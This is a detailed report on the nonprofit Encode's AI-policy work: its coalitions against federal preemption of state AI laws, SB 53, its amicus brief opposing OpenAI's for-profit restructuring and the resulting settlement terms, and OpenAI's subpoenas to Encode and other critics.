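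On November 19, Trahan called for a federal minimum standard that would let stricter state laws stand. That would remove much of the conflict, though someone would have to decide which laws count as stricter. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws and had made little progress on binding safeguards. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of the House in January.

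### Who ran the coalition?

Encode says on its website that it built and still runs the coalition against these attempts, but the main letters suggest several overlapping coalitions with different leaders.

| Date | Signers | Led or published by | Encode's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 260 state lawmakers | Encode, ARI and three other groups | Co-organizer |
| June 2025 | More than 140 organizations | Encode and three child-safety and youth groups | Co-leader |
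| November 2025 | More than 250 organizations | Demand Progress | Signer |
| November 2025 | More than 290 state lawmakers | ARI | None |
| June 2026 | About 200 state lawmakers | ARI | None |
| June 2026 | More than 130 organizations | Demand Progress | None |

Encode was most prominent in the first fight, especially among child-safety groups. The letters show only part of its work. Adam Billen, now its co-executive director, leads monthly coordination calls that Revanur said engage hundreds of allies. In June 2025 the ban's wording changed twice in about a week, and a small parents' group has no lawyer to work out whether a new exemption protects it. An organization that can explain the new text the same day is useful even if another one collects the signatures. Revanur said in the interview that Encode contributed alongside groups like ARI, which fits the record better than the website's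 account does.

### Why opposing is easier

Each group could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons, without having to support the laws the others favoured. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* presented this variety as a strength. The National Conference of State Legislatures, for example, objected to federal overreach, risks to children's privacy and safety, and disruption to broadband investment.

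Groups that support a bill together have to agree on its text. Suppose a parents' group wants a federal AI law to include the right to sue chatbot companies, a union wants limits on software that manages workers, and a frontier-safety group wants audits of the largest models. If they ask for all three, they take on every industry that opposes any of them, but if they drop one, an ally has less reason to stay. When the same groups oppose a ban, they can all ask Congress to delete it, and they win if Congress does nothing.

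Supporters of preemption had a harder time staying united. Revanur said the industry groups, trade associations and White House disagreed about how much to concede and what federal rules they wanted. The business associations had asked for preemption to last ten years, Americans for Prosperity had asked for a temporary pause, and the White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

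### Witnesses and limits

Encode tries not to speak for its allies. Revanur said Encode would rather have mothers whose children died after using AI companions tell their own stories than claim to be their ambassador. Musicians and actors likewise speak for themselves about voice cloning. This is more honest, and probably more persuasive, than having a policy lawyer describe someone else's loss. It helps much less with catastrophic risk, because there are no bereaved parents who can testify about it.

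Encode also limits what it will support. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, checks every child-safety bill that a partner brings for its effects on free speech. For example, a bill that required chatbots to verify every user's age might protect children but also force adults to identify themselves before asking about an illness or a political cause. Revanur said Encode values child safety and free speech equally. She did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support after such a review, so it is hard to tell how often these limits have hurt its relations with partners.

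### Deepfakes and nuclear weapons

Encode had worked with some of these allies before the preemption fights. In late 2024, Encode and ARI led more than 30 organizations in asking the House to pass two bills on sexual deepfakes. The signers included RAINN, which supports victims of sexual violence, the conservative American Principles Project, Public Citizen and a software industry association. One bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The other, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz had introduced the Take It Down Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, so Encode backed one of his bills shortly before fighting his moratorium.

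Free-speech advocates, including the digital-rights group EFF, objected mainly to the removal rule. If a politician wrongly reports a satirical picture as an intimate deepfake, the platform has two days to decide whether to remove it. The platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps the picture, but the law protects it if it removes the picture in good faith. The law also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal, so the platform's safe choice is to delete it. A penalty for false requests and a right to appeal would have helped the satirist without delaying the first removal. Supporters could defend that speed on the grounds that intimate deepfakes spread through a school within hours and a victim can't wait for a court. Encode does not discuss the objection in its press releases for the campaign, even though Calvin's reviews are meant to catch this kind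 of conflict.

Despite the disagreement, EFF's own letter opposed preemption, whether through the defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order.

Encode worked with very different partners on the nuclear provision. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 was, according to Encode, the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. It allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but makes it US policy to keep human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons. Encode said it helped the House and Senate armed services committees develop key parts of the text and led a coalition of former defence officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, championed the provision. It states a policy but sets no penalty, and few people in Congress wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons. Its main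 value to Encode may have been experience with the annual defence bill, which supporters of preemption tried to use to pass their own proposal a year later.

Encode also says it secured language in a Senate report directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritize research on AI reliability and on how models reach their outputs (interpretability). Such language guides an agency's spending but does not have the force of law.

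### Did the trust carry over to SB 53?

If work on nearer harms earned Encode trust that it could use for frontier bills, its earlier partners should have supported those bills too, ideally at some cost or with nothing in the bill for themselves. The best available evidence is a letter of September 24, 2025, in which Encode (2025), the youth group Design It For Us and 21 other organizations asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 53. Sorted by their main purpose, the signers were:

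| Type | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety and family | 11 | Children's Advocacy Institute, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, NoSo November, Parents Television and Media Council, ParentsTogether Action, Paving the Way Foundation, Project STAND, Rights4Girls, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, socialmediaharms.org |
| Technology policy, privacy and democracy | 5 | California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Center for Digital Democracy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Tech Oversight California |
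| Youth advocacy | 4 | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us, Young People's Alliance, Youth Power Project |
| Frontier safety | 2 | Encode, The Midas Project |
| Education | 1 | InnovateEDU |
| Civil rights | 0 | None |
| Labour | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and Rights4Girls, for example, could count as a civil-rights group. Even so, child-safety and youth groups make up 15 of the 23, and no union signed. This does not show that unions opposed the bill, and one of its co-sponsors was an economic-justice group.

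Of the 22 groups that signed with Encode for SB 53, 13 had also joined it in rejecting the moratorium compromise in June. That overlap would be expected if working together had built trust. But Design It For Us, the other lead signer, had its own contacts among groups critical of social media and may have recruited some of them. Encode's press release on the deepfake letter names eight of its partners, but only Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed for SB 53. RAINN had joined Encode against both deepfakes and the moratorium but did not sign. Stronger evidence would be a group's statement that it backed SB 53 because it trusted Encode's judgment, or a comparison with similar groups that had never worked with Encode.

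The signers' argument also gave child-safety groups their own reason to support the bill. In the longest part of the letter, they matched SB 53 point by point to the report of Newsom's working group. But they opened and closed with the harm social media had done to young people and the failure to regulate it, and they did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. They suggested that if similar guardrails had existed earlier, Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research, could have come forward sooner and without fear of reprisal. That comparison is misleading, because the harms to teenagers that Haugen described would not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophe. The signers may simply have thought that any transparency law for technology companies was a useful precedent, in which case their support shows less about whether they trusted Encode on catastrophic risk.

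### Do broad coalitions settle for too little?

In June 2025, Encode and its child-safety allies held out for removing the entire five-year ban on state AI laws, and succeeded. The child-safety groups could have accepted a ban that exempted their own laws but still blocked frontier rules. The coalition did not limit itself to asking for what every member could accept, as one this broad might.

Encode and the other sponsors of SB 53 gave up outside audits under pressure from business groups and because they needed Newsom's signature. The breadth of Encode's coalition does not seem to have been the reason, since a parents' group would probably not have objected to auditing AI companies. In the same talks, according to Revanur, Encode kept the bill's coverage of models that companies use internally, even though this was of little obvious interest to most of its child-safety allies.

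The coalition's breadth may still have made the loss of the audits easier to accept. The audits had already been dropped when the 23 organizations wrote to Newsom, and the signers praised what remained as "basic transparency measures". A parent who signed because of social media's harm to children had little reason to miss an audit of catastrophic risk. A coalition of only frontier-safety groups would probably have complained more, but it would also have had fewer allies in Sacramento.

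## Why did Encode oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and what came of it?

Encode opposed OpenAI's restructuring because the first version would have ended a nonprofit's control over one of the leading frontier AI companies. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let a revised version go ahead, in which the nonprofit chooses the company's directors but investors' profits have no cap. Encode made its case first in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in 2026, and then to the attorneys general.

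### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Donors gave it $130.5 million, but by 2019 it expected to need billions for computing, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which two of Encode's staff signed, sets out the limits that OpenAI placed on this business:

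- The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to put the mission first.
- Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.
- The nonprofit would control any AGI, and Microsoft, a major investor, would have no right to it.
- If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

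The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets, could enforce the directors' duty on the public's behalf.

On December 26, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would get shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it was planning the change because its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. Some recent investors could also take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

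Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. The directors owe no duty to the public itself. Only large shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit, and none had done so in any reported case in over a decade, according to Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025).

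Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, and six more months of testing would cost $5 billion in sales. Under the old structure, the directors had to delay the release if the mission required it, even if investors lost everything, and an attorney general could take them to court for releasing the model recklessly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also delay, but they could lawfully decide that the sales mattered more. Only shareholders could then sue them, and the shareholders would have profited from the early release.

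### Encode's brief

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI in federal court in Oakland, and late that year he asked for a preliminary injunction, which would pause the restructuring until the case ended. Encode supported him with an amicus brief, a filing by a non-party to help the court decide a case. The court's stamp shows that Encode filed the brief on December 27, one day after OpenAI announced its plan. Encode (2024) announced it in a press release dated December 29 as though it had filed that day.

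Musk had made four requests, and Encode supported only the one against the restructuring. It took no position on his complaints that OpenAI told investors not to fund its competitors, that OpenAI shared directors with Microsoft, and that its leaders did business with companies they had a stake in. The complaint about investors mattered mainly to xAI, which was itself a public benefit corporation when Musk started it in 2023. Musk's side consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360 lists a separate filing in which Microsoft opposed it.

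Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) includes the brief itself, which argues in five steps:

1. The public has an interest in safe AI. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode added that people who doubt this risk should still care about safety, because of algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses.
2. OpenAI's nonprofit has a legal duty to put that interest first. OpenAI had described its primary duty as one "to humanity", and a Delaware court had ruled in 1991 that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals.
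3. Under the plan, this duty would no longer govern the business, because a public benefit corporation's directors only have to balance the public benefit against profit.
4. The nonprofit would lose powers it might need in an emergency. It could no longer make the business help a competitor that was closer to AGI, or cancel investors' equity for the sake of safety.
5. No payment could make up for these losses. Altman had said that AGI would get built "exactly once", and OpenAI had warned investors that money might not matter much afterwards.

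The power to cancel equity would let the board eliminate investors' stakes if it thought a system was too dangerous, leaving them with no financial reason to press for its release. But Encode's only evidence for this power was a 2022 text message in which Altman mentioned it. The brief does not cite any agreement showing when the board could use the power or whether investors could challenge it.

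Encode's description of the directors' duties was better supported, since it could quote the Delaware statute. It asked how a for-profit company could legally stop competing with another company and start helping it. A public benefit corporation's directors might be able to defend that decision as part of the balancing the law requires, but nothing would oblige them to make it. The brief also cites polls in which most Americans were worried about AI, but people can worry about AI without caring whether a charity controls it.

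Encode did not discuss the best-known time the nonprofit's board used its control, when it fired Altman in 2023. Within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision last. This weakens Encode's claim about what the public would lose, though the public may still be better off with a weak safeguard than with none.

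### The ruling of March 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied all four requests on March 4, 2025. To get an injunction before trial, Musk had to show that he was likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, that fairness to both sides favoured an injunction, and that it would serve the public. Encode had dealt mainly with the public interest, but the judge based her decision on whether Musk was likely to win.

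Musk claimed that his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he intended. He had emails but no signed agreement. In one 2017 exchange, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered making it a for-profit himself. In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

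She did acknowledge the public interest, writing that if Musk's gifts had created a trust, preventing a breach of it would serve the public. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. She based the public interest on the charitable purposes in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and did not discuss whether AGI might be dangerous.

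Commentators disagreed about how much this should encourage OpenAI's critics. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), thought the judge had concluded that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in the plan. In *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous blogger who is not a lawyer replied that the judge's remarks on the public interest all depended on whether a trust existed, which she had left open. The blogger's reading is closer to the text, because nearly all the judge's remarks that favored OpenAI's critics were conditional.

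According to the same post, the judge accepted Encode's brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general. This only means that she allowed Encode to file it. Courts tend to grant such requests, as Encode's own lawyers pointed out, and the judge did not mention the brief in her ruling.

She did not, however, let twelve former OpenAI employees file a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had asked on their behalf on April 11, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). She refused because the brief "contains factual assertions" and would not help her with the legal issues. By then she was deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims. At that stage the court mostly considers whether claims are legally sound, so testimony about life inside OpenAI was of little use. Encode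 had filed earlier, while she still had to consider the public interest.

### Taking the case to the attorneys general

Musk's claim was about promises OpenAI's leaders had made to him. Encode's main legal argument was that the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had the clearest power to enforce that duty. In April 2025, a campaign called Not For Private Gain sent them both a letter, which had more than 30 signers when it became public on April 23 (Goldman, 2025).

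The first four names on the letter were Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief as its lawyer and now represented Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The other signers included nine more former OpenAI employees, about a dozen professors of law, business and economics, and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

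They asked the attorneys general to demand that OpenAI answer thirteen questions, such as who could act if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. They also asked them to stop the plan and preserve the existing limits, including nonprofit control, profit caps and the promise to help a competitor that was ahead. They wanted the nonprofit board to have its own staff and budget, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the business.

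OpenAI's main defence was that it needed conventional shares to compete. The signers replied that OpenAI beating its competitors would serve humanity only if OpenAI was more likely to build AGI responsibly. OpenAI's clearest claim to being different was its legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. Not for Private Gain also listed reasons to doubt that OpenAI was otherwise more careful than its competitors, including its broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team.

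The signers accepted that OpenAI might need a simpler structure for investors, but pointed out that it had never explained why this meant removing nonprofit control as well as the profit caps. OpenAI could answer that a nonprofit gains little from controlling a company that cannot afford to build frontier models. But OpenAI later completed its restructuring with the nonprofit still formally in control, which suggests that the signers were right to separate the question of control from that of the caps.

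### Two objections with different remedies

The restructuring gave both algorithmic-justice and frontier-safety advocates a reason to object. Someone who thinks AGI is mostly marketing can still object, on grounds of charity law and public accountability, when a charity collects tax-deductible donations, develops something valuable and lets private investors take it over. The same person might object if the charity were a hospital. Frontier-safety advocates were mainly concerned with who could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system.

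Several signers came from outside frontier safety. Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, signed alongside frontier-safety advocates such as Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo. Staff of the Young People's Alliance, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy also signed, months before their groups backed Encode on SB 53. No union or civil-rights organization signed.

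Labour leaders had joined nonprofits and foundations in a separate petition to Bonta on April 9. The signers mainly wanted the nonprofit to get adequate compensation for what it was giving up. Public Citizen had been writing to officials about OpenAI since January 2024. It wanted California and Delaware to consider dissolving the nonprofit, or at least to send its compensation to new, independent charities.

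If OpenAI had offered $200 billion for the nonprofit's control, and an independent foundation had spent some of the money on legal help for people harmed by biased software, many supporters of the April 9 petition might have considered that a good result. Encode would have had to oppose it, because it had told the court that no price was high enough. Its coalition with charity-law advocates was therefore most stable while everyone was opposing OpenAI's first plan, and a large enough offer could have split it.

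The brief also gives much more attention to AGI than to present harms. Algorithmic bias appears in one sentence, as a reason safety matters now, and neither of the emergency powers Encode wanted to protect has much to do with bias. A duty to all of humanity would in principle cover a job applicant rejected by a biased model, but Encode did not explain how the nonprofit's board would help that applicant.

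### What OpenAI changed in May

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. It still planned to create a public benefit corporation and confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the April 9 petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

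Calvin, Hedley, Whitmer and two others wrote to the attorneys general again that month. They welcomed the change but warned that "control" might mean very little. By default, a controlling shareholder can elect directors but does not run the company, and directors owe the same duties whoever elects them. If the nonprofit fired a board for releasing a risky model, the new directors would still have to weigh shareholders' profits and might make the same decision. An attorney general would have trouble stepping in, because she oversees the nonprofit and could reach the company only through the powers the nonprofit kept.

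They therefore asked that the company's founding document require directors to put the mission ahead of profit. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit, especially the power to fire the company's directors and executives, or some other independent means of enforcement.

### The terms of October 2025

On October 27, California signed its agreement with OpenAI, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The next day Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the deal in court. OpenAI then completed the restructuring.

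A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists Delaware's main conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that the nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can stop a product's release. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

| What the campaign wanted | What the attorneys general accepted |
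|---|---|
| The nonprofit can fire the company's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints and removes them |
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Public safety and security come before shareholders' interests |
| The attorneys general can enforce the company's duty to the mission | OpenAI makes commitments to both states and must give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes |
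| Most of the nonprofit's directors have no personal interest in the business | Within a year, at least two of them do not also sit on the company's board |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No cap; the nonprofit owns about 26% |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit keeps access to the company's research and intellectual property |

Encode and its allies did best on safety. In the example of the model that might help someone make a pathogen, the company's directors are no longer allowed to decide that $5 billion in sales outweighs the risk. But the condition covers only safety and security, so it would not settle a dispute about who gets to use AGI or who receives the wealth from it.

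They did worst on money, although whether the nonprofit gains or loses depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors to the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit to the rest. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas its 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion now. In this example, the nonprofit is worse off once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The public would lose the most if AGI transformed the whole economy, which is the kind of success OpenAI had designed the caps for.

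Some critics think the nonprofit's control will be weak in practice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the Inquirer that it was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards gives his objection some force. A director who sits on both may have to vote on the nonprofit's behalf to block a release that she has just approved for the company. Two directors without that conflict can raise an alarm, but they can't outvote the others. Still, the nonprofit has specific powers that it would not have had under the December 2024 plan.

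### Did Encode improve the outcome?

Encode says it "improved the outcome". The final terms are clearly better, from its point of view, than OpenAI's first plan, but it is much harder to tell how much Encode contributed to the improvement.

OpenAI announced its change of plan less than three weeks after the April letter, but the attorneys general had been at work for much longer. Jennings began her review more than a year before October 2025, so before Encode filed its brief, and Bonta said his investigation lasted a year and a half. Public Citizen had written to officials five times by the end of 2024, Musk was suing, and more than 50 California nonprofit leaders had supported the April 9 petition. OpenAI also had a strong reason to settle, because half of SoftBank's agreed $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring, and OpenAI could not safely go ahead while either attorney general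 might sue to block it.

The second letter is better evidence of Encode's influence than the first. In May, after OpenAI had agreed in general to keep nonprofit control, Calvin and his co-signers explained what was missing. They asked that the nonprofit have the power to fire the company's directors and that the company have a duty to put the mission first. OpenAI's announcement that month had promised neither. In October the nonprofit received that power, and the company accepted a version of the duty limited to safety and security. But Jennings's office knows Delaware corporate law at least as well as the signers do, and could have found the same gaps without help. Neither attorney general has published a record of who made which demands.

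Encode's claim is therefore believable if it means Encode was one of several groups that helped. It had a larger part in the second letter than the number of names suggests, because two of the five signers were Calvin and the lawyer who had signed Encode's brief. Encode did this work while negotiating SB 53, and as a result later had to deal with a subpoena from OpenAI over suspected links to Musk.

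### Musk's trial

Musk's case went to a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had waited too long to sue. Their finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors did not decide the question the judge had called a toss-up. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, according to Fortune (2026).

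The verdict did not affect the terms OpenAI had agreed to with the two states in October 2025. Enforcement is up to the states' elected attorneys general, whose successors may be less interested in how OpenAI's boards behave.

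## Was Encode independent of Elon Musk and of its funders?

Nobody has published evidence that Elon Musk funded or directed Encode. OpenAI suspected a link, and in August 2025 it used Musk's lawsuit to demand Encode's donor list, its documents about OpenAI and its communications about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was co-sponsoring. Encode refused, and OpenAI did not get the material.

Encode's dependence on its actual donors is a more serious question. Two frontier-safety funders announced $766,000 for it in 2025, when it had three full-time employees. Encode had already taken the positions these funders favour before either announcement, but without money of that kind it would have had trouble paying people to advance them.

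### What a lawyer can demand from an outsider

Before a US federal trial, each side can collect evidence in a stage called discovery. A lawyer for either side can, without a judge's prior approval, send a subpoena ordering someone outside the case to hand over documents or testify. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the search must be proportionate to what is at stake in the case.

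The cheapest way to resist a subpoena is to send written objections, usually within 14 days. The recipient can then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann explains in Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that this can cost as much as complying.

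The First Amendment, which protects people's freedom to organize, gives advocacy groups a further defence. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states applied it to a campaign over a California ballot measure. Under its ruling, if disclosure would discourage people from taking part in a campaign, the side that wants the papers must show that they are highly relevant and that it can't get them elsewhere. The ruling covered a campaign's internal messages about strategy, so Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, would have had a stronger claim to protect texts to his colleagues than emails to legislators.

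### Two subpoenas in August

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate who was helping Musk. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company, which called the offer a "sham bid" meant to hurt its fundraising. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of waging a campaign against it through the bid, press statements, social media posts and lawsuits. In August the judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims, according to NDTV. Proof that he had secretly paid advocacy groups to attack OpenAI would have helped its case. OpenAI also told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the bid, though Fortune (2025) reports that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent.

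OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that this happened in early August. A sheriff's deputy surprised Calvin by bringing his subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI later said that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was unusual to serve the general counsel individually as well as the organization.

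The San Francisco Standard first reported OpenAI's questions in September, when they seemed to be only about Musk and Zuckerberg. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company's critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funds them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether the critics' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

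Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before describing the rest. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he did not want the bill to become a story about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He published his account on X on October 10, and according to Revanur it got 6 million views. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

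### What OpenAI asked for, and why

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the nine requests for documents, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, including any part he had played in founding Encode, any gifts, any coordination or communications about OpenAI, any involvement in an open letter to the company, and his attempt to buy it. Two of the six also named Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute.

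The other three requests were much wider:

- the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or possible changes to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

Kwon argued that it was strange for a safety organization to side with Musk, who he believed was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Encode's amicus brief had made it one of the first outsiders to support Musk in the case, and Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Kwon described the subpoena as routine fact-gathering that did not accuse Encode of anything.

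Some of this criticism is fair. Encode backed Musk's request to halt the restructuring, and its published donor list omits amounts and the names of individual donors. But supporting Musk on that point was weak evidence of a hidden link to him, because many people in frontier safety opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, and Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief in the case.

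Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with some of the subpoenaed groups, wrote on X that it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief. He added that Encode's brief already contained funding information. That information may show who paid for the brief, but not necessarily everyone who paid Encode's salaries.

Calvin said of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." He said OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Musk and Encode's funders. He objected mainly to OpenAI's demand for private messages about a bill still under negotiation, including messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

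Kwon replied that lawyers normally begin with words like "all" and then negotiate a narrower search. That practice is common, but it does not fully explain the SB 53 request, which mentions Musk only as an example, after the word "including". Other requests on the same list are limited to Musk and his associates, so the lawyers could easily have limited this one too. If Calvin had texted a legislator's aide about whether the sponsors would give up outside audits, the request would have covered that message even though it had nothing to do with Musk, and OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill at the time.

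Kwon also said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. OpenAI proposed, among other things, treating companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key duties. Revanur said Encode knew from conversations in Sacramento that OpenAI was still lobbying against the bill after dropping its formal opposition. Whether or not OpenAI's position counted as opposition, it gave the company an interest in what the bill's sponsors were saying privately.

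This does not prove that OpenAI's leaders meant to spy on the negotiations. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon did not offer that explanation, and he defended the requests even after critics had pointed out how broad they were.

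### The Midas Project and the other critics

At least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas by October 20. One was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had published a long report on OpenAI and organized an open letter to it. On August 19 a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal documents. Like Calvin, Johnston received one subpoena for himself and one for his organization. OpenAI wanted to know all his funding sources and see everything he had on its governance, which would have included confidential conversations with former employees.

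The Midas Project had filed nothing in Musk's case and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. If Musk were funding it, Johnston told Field, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it." Kwon said several groups had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have suspected almost anyone who criticized its plan.

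OpenAI had particularly thin evidence against another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a community charity, months after the foundation had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk.

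Even an unenforced subpoena can be expensive for a small group. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

### Did OpenAI ever enforce its demands?

On August 29, a magistrate judge at least temporarily blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and any role Meta played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The court had earlier allowed some of this discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". OpenAI had insisted that its requests were targeted.

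Calvin cited the judge's criticism in his thread. The criticism supports his general complaint, but it came from a ruling in OpenAI's dispute with Musk, and the judge was not deciding whether Encode had to answer. The ruling made it harder for OpenAI to justify asking Encode about the bid and Meta, but left open whether OpenAI could demand a list of donors or documents on SB 53.

Encode objected in writing and said it would not turn over any documents. OpenAI would have needed a court order to get them. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objections. Kwon wrote that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and added that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." The demands therefore lapsed without a ruling on whether they were lawful.

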